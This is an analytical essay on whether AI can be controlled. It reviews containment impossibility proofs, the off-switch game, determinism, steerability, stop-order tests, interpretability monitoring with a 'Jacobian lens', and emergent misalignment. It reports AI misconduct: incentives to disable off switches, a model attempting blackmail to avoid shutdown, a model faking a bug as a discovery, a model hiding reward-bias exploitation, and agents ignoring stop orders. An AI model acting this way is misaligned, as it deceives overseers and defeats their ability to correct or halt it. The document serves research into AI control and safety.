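- Under **aligned** control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
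- Under **delegated** control, it does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

According to Yampolskiy, each step down this list gives up some control for safety. The first car will obey a dangerous order, while the passenger cannot direct the last one at all. This claim depends on the definition of control. Under the tracking condition for meaningful human control, the car that stops abruptly on the highway is badly controlled because it does not respond to the danger to the people behind it.

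Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control uses a paradox. Somebody gives the car the order "Disobey!" If the car obeys, it has to disobey, so it violates the order. If it disobeys, it also violates the order. Since the car fails to follow an explicit order either way, he concludes that explicit control can never be complete.

The contradiction comes from the order itself and would arise for any machine, however simple. ISO/IEC's definition of an out-of-control state covers only *feasible* instructions, and no machine could carry out this one. A designer can also avoid the paradox by limiting the car to a fixed list of commands, such as "stop" and "turn left", none of which refers to obedience. The paradox shows that a system cannot obey every sentence phrased as an order, but not that the car might ignore an order to stop.

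Yampolskiy himself narrowed the claim a year later. In their survey, he and Mario Brcic classify the result as proven only "under degenerate conditions". They point out that the proof covers only explicit control and applies equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to a person trying to control herself. A sergeant can order a private to disobey, but this doesn't show that armies cannot control their soldiers. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether the other three kinds of control are possible.

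For those kinds, Yampolskiy had offered arguments rather than proofs. On delegated control, he argues against a proposal by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would no longer be us, so the AI would be serving somebody else. He adds that an adviser who shared our values would not be very useful. This second point is mistaken, because advisers can be useful for what they know. A patient whose doctor also wants her to recover still needs the doctor's medical knowledge.

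Manuel Alfonseca, a computer scientist who has his own proof about superintelligence, told Yuan (2021) that programs as intelligent as humans would raise the question of whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Minai (2025) bases a standard on the same comparison between AI and people in *Bounded Alignment*, a position paper. He argues that it is unreasonable to expect more of such systems than of well-behaved people and trained animals, so the goal should be behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. But societies can tolerate imperfect control over people partly because one person can usually do only limited harm. Minai expects artificial agents to out-think humans and to keep learning for much longer than a human lifetime, which makes the human standard less reassuring.

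### The halting problem and containment

The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) starts from the halting problem and does not depend on a paradoxical order. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every program and every input.

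His proof also relies on self-reference. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will finish. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no program can solve every case of it in finite time.

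Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a program called Harm. Given any program R and input D, it always finishes and correctly answers whether R will harm people when it runs on D.
2. Now write a second program, HaltHarm. It takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I, and then does something that harms people.
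3. T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to its second instruction and harms people. If T never finishes, HaltHarm never gets that far.
4. Ask Harm whether HaltHarm will harm people when it receives T and I. The answer will be yes if T finishes on I and no if it does not.
5. Harm could therefore settle the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

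To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program, that its inputs may be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. They call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs the output of Harm, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

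The definition also requires a strategy to allow harmless actions, so one that never lets the machine act fails, even though it would keep everyone safe. Many cautious strategies lie between that one and a perfect one. For example, a checker could spend up to an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless, and refuse the program if it found none. It would always give an answer and need never pass a harmful program, but it would have to refuse some harmless ones, and the theorem does not show how many. Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, calls the containment algorithm "unusable" in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. That is fair for an algorithm that must judge every program correctly, but a checker with a time limit could be useful if it cleared enough of the programs people wanted to run.

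An undecidable problem can also have many easy cases. One is deciding whether to install HaltHarm. The second of its two instructions harms people, so a reviewer would reject it without working out which inputs trigger the harm. Tic-tac-toe programs are easy to approve because they have no instruction that harms people. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs and inputs, but it does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

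Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could not be one of these easy cases, because it could simulate any program. But simulating a program is different from acting on its instructions in the world. They quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and eraser can in effect run any program. Such a person could work through HaltHarm line by line without hurting anyone, and a computer could run any program it received and only print the result. The theorem shows that no method can sort all powerful machines into harmful and harmless ones. Showing that a particular superintelligence cannot be checked would also require knowing how its simulations lead to actions.

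The "busy beaver" problem illustrates how hard prediction can be. It asks which Turing machine with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every number of states, but enough work can solve it for some. In 2016, mathematicians had exact answers only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 of the five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The winning machine halts after 47,176,870 steps. The six-state case shows how quickly the work can grow, since the record-holder in 2016 wrote more than 10^18267 symbols.

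Rice's theorem extends the result beyond harm to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. A checker can easily establish, for example, that a program contains no instruction for using a network. Designers can therefore sometimes limit what a machine is able to do instead of predicting what it will do. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. That may be true of some of its behaviour, but a system can be undecidable as a whole and still be predictable in most situations its users care about.

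These limits hold even for deterministic systems. Turing's machines always do the same thing with the same input, yet the halting problem is undecidable for them. Yampolskiy describes the control of deterministic systems as "a much easier and theoretically solvable problem". It may well be easier, but making a system deterministic would not be enough to exempt it from Turing's proof.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, the 2021 journal version of the containment argument, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called "total containment" impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk clarified in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety. Alfonseca and colleagues had already conceded something similar in the 2016 version, noting that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee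 and are confident for practical purposes that their phones will not start a nuclear war. But they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They also think that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, works only for classes of programs too restricted to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty.

### Systems built to halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no program can decide, for every AI model, whether all of its outputs meet a given standard. They conclude that designers should build models from parts and operations already proved sound, instead of training an arbitrary model and trying to verify it later. The first property they want to secure is that the system always halts.

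An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, and then stops. If its input is L bits long, a tester could in principle run it on all 2^L possible inputs and check every output, so the question is decidable. This is usually impossible in practice. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10^236 possible inputs. Melo and colleagues mention a way to check whole regions of inputs at once, which would be more manageable.

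They also propose a filter, in which a second program checks each input and output. If the check fails, the system replaces the output with a stock answer known to pass. No unacceptable output can then get through, even if nobody understands the model. The filter makes the system slower, and the stock answers may make it less useful.

The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues recognise that writing the judge is the main difficulty. In the lender's case, a program could easily enforce a cap on the size of each loan, but it could not determine from one refusal whether the lender treats applicants fairly. The filter therefore replaces the problem of understanding the model with the problem of stating what people want. This is progress where people can write down the standard, but it helps little where the original difficulty was value alignment.

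Loops can break the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, and nothing in the model ensures that it will. Developers solve this by stopping generation after a fixed number of steps. But if they turn the model into an agent by feeding its outputs back in as new inputs, they create another loop, which may run forever even though each step halts. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss a harmful pattern across outputs, such as the secretary agent's refusals to students.

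Melo and colleagues' remedy is to make the whole agent halt, for example with a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They want few enough final states, perhaps 32 (2^5), for specialists to examine each one. They allow far more checking in total, and give 2^80 checks as an example of a tractable number. A computer making a billion checks a second would need about 38 million years to finish, and a million such computers would need about 38 years.

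Halting also does not make a system safe. An agent that reaches its limit halfway through moving a patient's records may leave them split between two hospitals. In the preprint of the paper published as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues stated that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. The same method could even produce a provably misaligned system.

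### The off-switch game

A guarantee that a machine will eventually stop does not help someone who needs to stop it immediately. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether a machine that pursues a goal would let a person switch it off. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so while it is off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody has given it a desire to survive.

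In their game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how much the action is worth to a person. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to do what is best by her standards.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and not acting yields 0. If the person judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Deferring has the highest expected value, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

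Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person judges perfectly, the robot never does better by bypassing her, and it does strictly better by deferring whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. In the example, deferring gains 8 over acting at once, because it avoids the expected harm (0.4 × 20), and 6 over switching off, because it keeps the expected benefit. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of these two gains. Deferring helps because the person's decision carries information about what she wants. If she tossed a coin instead, deferring would yield an expected −1, half the −2 from acting at once, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

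If the person makes mistakes, wrongly judging both good and bad actions at rate e, the expected value of deferring is 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e. This is better than switching off as long as she errs less than 3/7 of the time, or about 43 percent. Deferring even to a rather poor judge can be worthwhile for the robot in this example because it is very unsure whether the action is good.

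That changes as the robot becomes more certain. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20, the incentive shrinks as follows:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Incentive to defer | Human error rate that removes the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

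A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing from deferring to a perfect judge and loses 10e by deferring to one who errs with probability e. If it is certain the action is bad, it switches itself off, since deferring would yield −20e. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of a person's preferences has a reason to bypass her if she makes any mistakes.

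The robot chooses based on its beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose it puts the probability that the action is good at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.6, and the person errs 10 percent of the time. The robot expects 9.7 from acting and about 8.9 from deferring, so it acts without asking her. Acting actually yields −2 on average, whereas deferring would yield 4.6. Learning more about human values makes a robot more useful but also gives it less reason to wait for permission. The person loses little by this if the robot has learned those values correctly, but if it has only become more confident, she can no longer correct it when correction would be most valuable.

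A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on his own. The car has the correct objective and the toddler does not know when it should stop, so giving him an off switch would be irresponsible. By the same reasoning, however, an overconfident car could override a competent adult.

A single error rate is a crude model of human judgement, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore set the probability that the person allows the action to 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is what the action is worth to her and β measures how erratic she is. With β = 10, she would wrongly stop the good action about 27 percent of the time and wrongly allow the bad one about 12 percent of the time. Deferring to her in the original example would then yield about 3.4 on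 average.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C). Here π′ is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value to her rises, E[π′] is the average of π′ over the robot's beliefs, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person responds to what is at stake. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these particular distributions, which it describes as typically unrealistic, and shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

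Designers could strengthen a robot's incentive to defer to humans by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this also makes it worse at choosing which action to propose. In their simulations, the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces the robot's value more when it has more actions to choose from, so they expect human oversight to be harder to preserve as an AI's decisions become more complex.

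The game also covers only one decision. It assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the person and that her choice about the switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what she wants from those sources, and only then decide whether to act.

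## Experiments on finished models: repeating, steering and reading them

The theorems and the off-switch game describe idealised machines. The easiest real system to test is a finished model, one whose weights no longer change, because test results for it do not go out of date as they do for the lender's model. If a finished model is still hard to control, the likely causes are its complexity, its non-determinism, and the new tasks or tools people give it. Most of the experiments concern language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

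### Repeating an answer

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature determines how often the software picks a less likely token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. For any other temperature T above 0, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, it squares them, which gives about 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. At temperature 0, it always picks the more likely token.

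Much of the variety in a chatbot's answers is therefore deliberate, and setting the temperature to 0 should remove it. In practice some variation remains, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces to rounding and to how servers divide up their work.

Computers do most of a model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. If a computer kept only three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 would come out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the first sum is rounded to 10^20, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines added eight numbers, whose true sum is 0, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all extremely close to 0.

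When a language model answers a question, the order of additions varies because of other people's requests. A server handles requests in batches, and to keep its processors busy it may split up a long sum differently when the batch is small. Thinking Machines found that the variation does not come from the many processors on a graphics chip finishing their work at unpredictable times, which is a common explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on one chip gives exactly the same result each time.

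A user cannot see how busy the server is, so the system is non-deterministic to her. Someone who could see every request would find it deterministic, because the same set of requests always produces the same outputs.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Alibaba's large language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, partway through a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

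Both continuations are true, and the model probably gave them almost equal probabilities, so a rounding error could decide between them. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so one small difference can change the rest of the text. The 992 answers that mentioned Queens must have diverged again later, since no version appeared more than 78 times. This matters little in a short biography, but if a lender used a language model to judge applications, the same kind of rounding error could turn a borderline acceptance into a refusal.

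The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines rewrote parts of the software to do this, all 1,000 answers were identical. The repeatable software is slower, however. In a test with a smaller model, the ordinary software produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 62 percent longer than the ordinary software. Thinking Machines had put little effort into making it faster, so the gap could shrink. A different chip or a new version of the software may still change the answers.

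An operator can therefore choose whether to pay for repeatability. This choice matters for responsibility, because an operator who decided not to pay is in a weak position to complain later that nobody can reproduce a harmful answer.

Repeatability is different from predictability. A model may always give the same answer to a question even though nobody can predict that answer without running the model. For example, a repeatable credit model could treat two almost identical applicants differently for no reason that the lender could have foreseen. By contrast, nobody can make a fair die repeat a roll, but anyone can predict that about 100 of its next 600 rolls will be sixes.

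Repeatability makes testing more efficient because one run shows what happens for a given input, so testers can use further runs to try different inputs. Investigators can also replay a failure and check whether a repair changes the result, if they kept the input, the model and the software.

### Steering the output

A user may want a particular output, not just the same one each time. In control theory, the mathematics of directing a system through its inputs, the reachable set contains every output that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting point. If a shower can run at any temperature from 15 to 40 degrees, those temperatures are its reachable set. The controllable set contains the outputs that the user can reach from every starting point.

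*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to conversations with generative models, which produce text or images. The starting point is the opening text, the inputs are the user's messages, and the output is a measurable feature, such as sentence length. In one example, a conversation can open in four ways, and the user asks for sentences of various lengths. The model can produce lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 8, each from exactly three of the four openings.

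None of these lengths is controllable in the strict sense, because each is unreachable from one opening. Cheng and colleagues therefore define a looser α-controllable set, in which the user can reach each output from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starting points. If α is 0.25, all four lengths qualify.

Nobody can try every possible message, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set by sampling. They divide the possible measurements into N bins and look for every bin that a random input hits with probability at least p. The chance of missing a particular one of these bins in m independent tries is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this at or below δ requires m ≥ log(δ/N)/log(1 − p), and Cheng and colleagues also require m ≥ N. With ten bins and both p and δ set at 5 percent, 104 tries are enough. To estimate the controllable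 set, the tester repeats this from a sample of starting points and keeps only the outputs reached from all of them.

The method works without access to the model's internals, so an outside assessor could use it. It is less useful for rare dangers. Suppose the two bins are "safe" and "unsafe". To be 95 percent sure of seeing an unsafe output that occurs once in a thousand tries, the tester needs about 3,700 tries from a single starting point, or about 3.7 million if the output occurs once in a million tries. The tries must also be random draws from a set of inputs the tester has chosen, whereas an attacker searches for one that works. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not carry over to a different set of inputs.

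In their main experiment, they asked three small language models for stories with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each story. If the score was wrong, the next message told the model its score, the score the user wanted, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each conversation lasted five turns.

Without examples in the first message, none of the models became fully controllable in those five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range to within 0.1 from at least nine in ten starting points, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot the target instead of moving steadily closer to it, even though each message included the requested score and the last score.

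A model may be able to produce every score and still miss the one requested. With five examples, both Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range, but Qwen3-4B followed the requests more closely, with a median error of 0.09. Larger models generally did better. Among the Qwen models, the share of the range that users could reach kept growing with size, up to the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. Without examples, though, that model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for scores chosen at random.

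Results also varied by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers and strings of a requested length. When asked to draw between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind, the best image model was typically off by about 3.5. Image models were even worse at putting an object in a requested part of the picture, and Cheng and colleagues found that image saturation was not controllable at all. This fits Chin and colleagues' view that control depends on the goal as well as the system.

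Cheng and colleagues found the same broad patterns for the language models whether they used random sampling or always picked the most likely token. Making these models' output repeatable would therefore not make them much easier to steer.

The experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may follow such requests better. "Uncontrollable" here refers only to the kinds of message that Cheng and colleagues tried, so another user might find wording that works. A user who cannot get the right formality can still switch the model off. An unreachable output can sometimes be an advantage. If no message from any starting point could make a model produce instructions for a weapon, its users would have less control over it, but everyone else would be safer.

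### Obeying an order to stop

How a model responds to requests about formality does not show whether it will stop when a controller tells it to. Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that aligning a model with human values during training is not enough, because people also need to be able to stop, override, redirect or restrict it while it is running. They call this controllability, and add that the model should remain useful when nobody is giving it such orders.

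In a test on 900 high-risk tasks, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed to yield in about 567, a rate of 0.63. Adding one set of safeguards lowered the rate to 0.58, or about 45 fewer failures, and another lowered it to 0.59, or about 36 fewer. The difference of about nine tasks is too small to show that either set is better.

These figures measure more than obedience. Li and colleagues count a failure when the agent continues with a restricted activity despite an explicit safety or control condition. Such failures include carrying on after a stop signal and giving harmful help that the agent should have refused. An agent can be good at stopping when told to but bad at refusing harmful requests, or the reverse.

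One agent might accept every request, including harmful ones, but stop as soon as an authorised operator tells it to. Another might refuse all harmful requests but ignore stop orders during legitimate work. The first could easily get the worse score on this measure, although its operator has more control over it. The second is closer to value alignment, at least until it ignores an operator who has noticed a mistake and is trying to stop it.

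An agent's refusal of a harmful request does not show that it obeys its controller if it would have refused without being told. This holds even if, as Li and colleagues could argue, every task states a condition, so an agent that gives the harmful help has also disobeyed. A clearer test would give agents harmless work and then order them to stop, so that a bad score could only mean disobedience. The test would also need to measure how well the agents work when nobody intervenes, because an agent that never does anything would pass the stopping test.

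The rate of 0.63 still matters to anyone who planned to use this agent in high-risk work, since each failure was of one kind or the other. It is much weaker evidence of how often the agent would ignore an off switch. An order sent to the agent as text works only if the model follows it, whereas an operator can cut off the agent's access to tools whatever the model does.

### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

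A controller could intervene earlier if it could see what a model was about to do and why. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the controller can read it. This helps only if the written reasoning matches what drives the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be inaccurate. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with colleagues, point to 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had reached the result. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the way people invent explanations for their own choices. A model could have picked up the schoolbook explanation of addition from its training text while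 its network learned another method. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability, meaning it had become harder for people to follow what a model is doing.

Researchers can also examine the network itself. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. The lens takes the numbers at a middle layer and produces a ranked list of the words those numbers make the model more likely to write, either next or later in the text.

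To build the lens, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the numbers at one layer, h_ℓ, affects the numbers at the final layer, h_final. They averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts to get the matrix J_ℓ = E[∂h_final/∂h_ℓ]. The lens multiplies h_ℓ by this matrix and then applies the model's usual step for choosing words, which produces the list. Averaging picks out a general tendency to say a word rather than an effect specific to one text.

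One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. To test whether the model had used the idea of a spider to get the answer, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the numbers that corresponded to "spider" with the part for "ant", and the answer changed to 6.

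They repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. It produced the predicted answer in 70 percent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate idea took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the idea before it had worked out the answer, so the effect probably did not come from a trace of the answer 6 in the "ant" numbers.

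A swap like this lets the controller intervene inside the model as well as read it. However, a failure rate of three in ten would be far too high for an emergency control.

The lens can also help check whether written reasoning is faithful. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest words in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. The model's performance suffered much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Some of the calculation therefore seems to have taken place in the written text. A reader would see that part of what produced the answer, but the text could still leave out other influences.

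In another test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant at an invented company. It read that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71 percent of runs, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs.

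Gurnee and colleagues then removed the parts of the model's internal numbers associated with "fake", "fictional" and similar words. After this change, the model called the situation a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7 percent. Its written statements about a test thus reflected something that affected its behaviour. In most runs it still refused, often saying that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on treating the situation as a test. But a test can overstate a model's safety if the model behaves better because it recognises the test.

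In other cases the text left out what appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its answer so that it picked the option the model had rejected. The word "BUT" rose sharply in the lens, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the option the researchers had picked, with no sign of disagreement in the answer.

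In one coding session, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens when the model wrote that it would add the bug, before its text contained any word that suggested deception.

### What the lens can miss

The lens shows only part of what a network is doing. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Sonnet 4.5 as it read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information the lens picked up controlled some tasks and had no effect on others.

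In some tasks the relevant information did not appear in the lens. The model broke lines at about the right length, so it must have kept some track of the length, but no numbers appeared. Numbers did appear when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long a line was. They conclude that routine processing can bypass the part of the network that the lens reads, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might do so too. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

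Readings are more informative when an investigator knows what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that rate its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared consistently in the lens across every type of question they tried, even unrelated ones such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens, an older tool that skips the averaging step, detected neither word in the model with the hidden aim.

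This is good evidence that the lens can detect a hidden aim, but the investigators already knew what the aim was. An auditor who did not know would have to notice two significant words among many ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat". The lens also scores only single tokens, and some aims have no single-word name. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, appears as two separate words.

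A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related. "Fake" appeared in the blackmail test when the model treated the situation as invented, in the coding session when the model was inventing a bug, and in a third case when Claude Opus 4.5 read false search results that a tester had planted. An alarm triggered by "fake" would go off both when a model was deceiving someone and when it had noticed that someone was deceiving it, so a person would still have to read the conversation to tell which had happened.

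Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as a way to flag conversations for review that takes little computation, but they do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, contributed to the commentary with Dehaene and colleagues and independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If a model is closed, people can use the lens only if the company gives them access to the model's internal numbers. A regulator or a refused loan applicant without that access would have to rely on what the company chose to report. Cheng and colleagues' sampling method does not need this access, but it can show only which outputs are out of reach, not what inside the model prevents them.

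## Experiments on models that go on learning

Many AI systems change after their first training, unlike the finished models in those experiments. Some changes alter the model's weights, and others alter only the material and software around it.

### What can change after the first training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common version that takes few computing resources, keeps the original weights W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model runs on W = W₀ + (α/r)BA. The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α affects its size. An operator who has kept W₀ can undo the change by removing the added term.

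Reinforcement learning also changes the weights. Software gives the model's behaviour a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a product, the scores might be based on customers' ratings.

An agent can also learn, and so change its behaviour, while its weights stay fixed. It may save notes on earlier tasks and read them before the next one, write new tools for itself, or rewrite its own instructions and workflow. People can read and delete notes much more easily than they can interpret a weight. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes agents that keep reusing a procedure after circumstances have changed, because nothing makes them test it again.

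### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to do one narrow thing badly could make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no mention of it. In one example, the code copied a file and then let every user of the computer change the copy.

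*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write insecure code. The model did so more than 80 percent of the time on new programming requests, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and it told a user fed up with their husband to consider a hitman.

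To measure this, they sampled answers to eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50 percent.

The researchers also trained three kinds of comparison model. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. None became misaligned in the same way. The 2025 results came from ten training runs for the insecure-code model and six for each comparison model.

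The flawed code alone does not explain the effect, because the educational version used identical code without producing it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention matters. Supplying flawed code for a lesson is helpful, unlike slipping the same flaws into a customer's program.

The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it could have passed a safety test that only counted refusals. Fine-tuning could also produce a model that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message, and a tester who did not know the word would probably find nothing wrong.

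The 20 percent figure overstates how often an ordinary question would get a misaligned answer. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team chose its eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

### Why narrow training can have broad effects

A language model uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Suppose one internal feature makes every kind of malicious text more likely. Training could then make insecure code more likely by strengthening that feature, which would also make malicious advice more likely.

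Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence of such a feature. They compared models' internal activations before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that separates activations into features. A "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled the misalignment, and they could use it to predict which models would become misaligned.

Other researchers have found similar patterns in models they fine-tuned separately. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who used these patterns to suppress misalignment across models. It remains unclear whether the same parts of the network are responsible in each model.

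Some evidence also suggests that developers could anticipate the damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal numbers before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, and showed that seemingly minor properties of the training data could change the result.

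### Results on other and newer models

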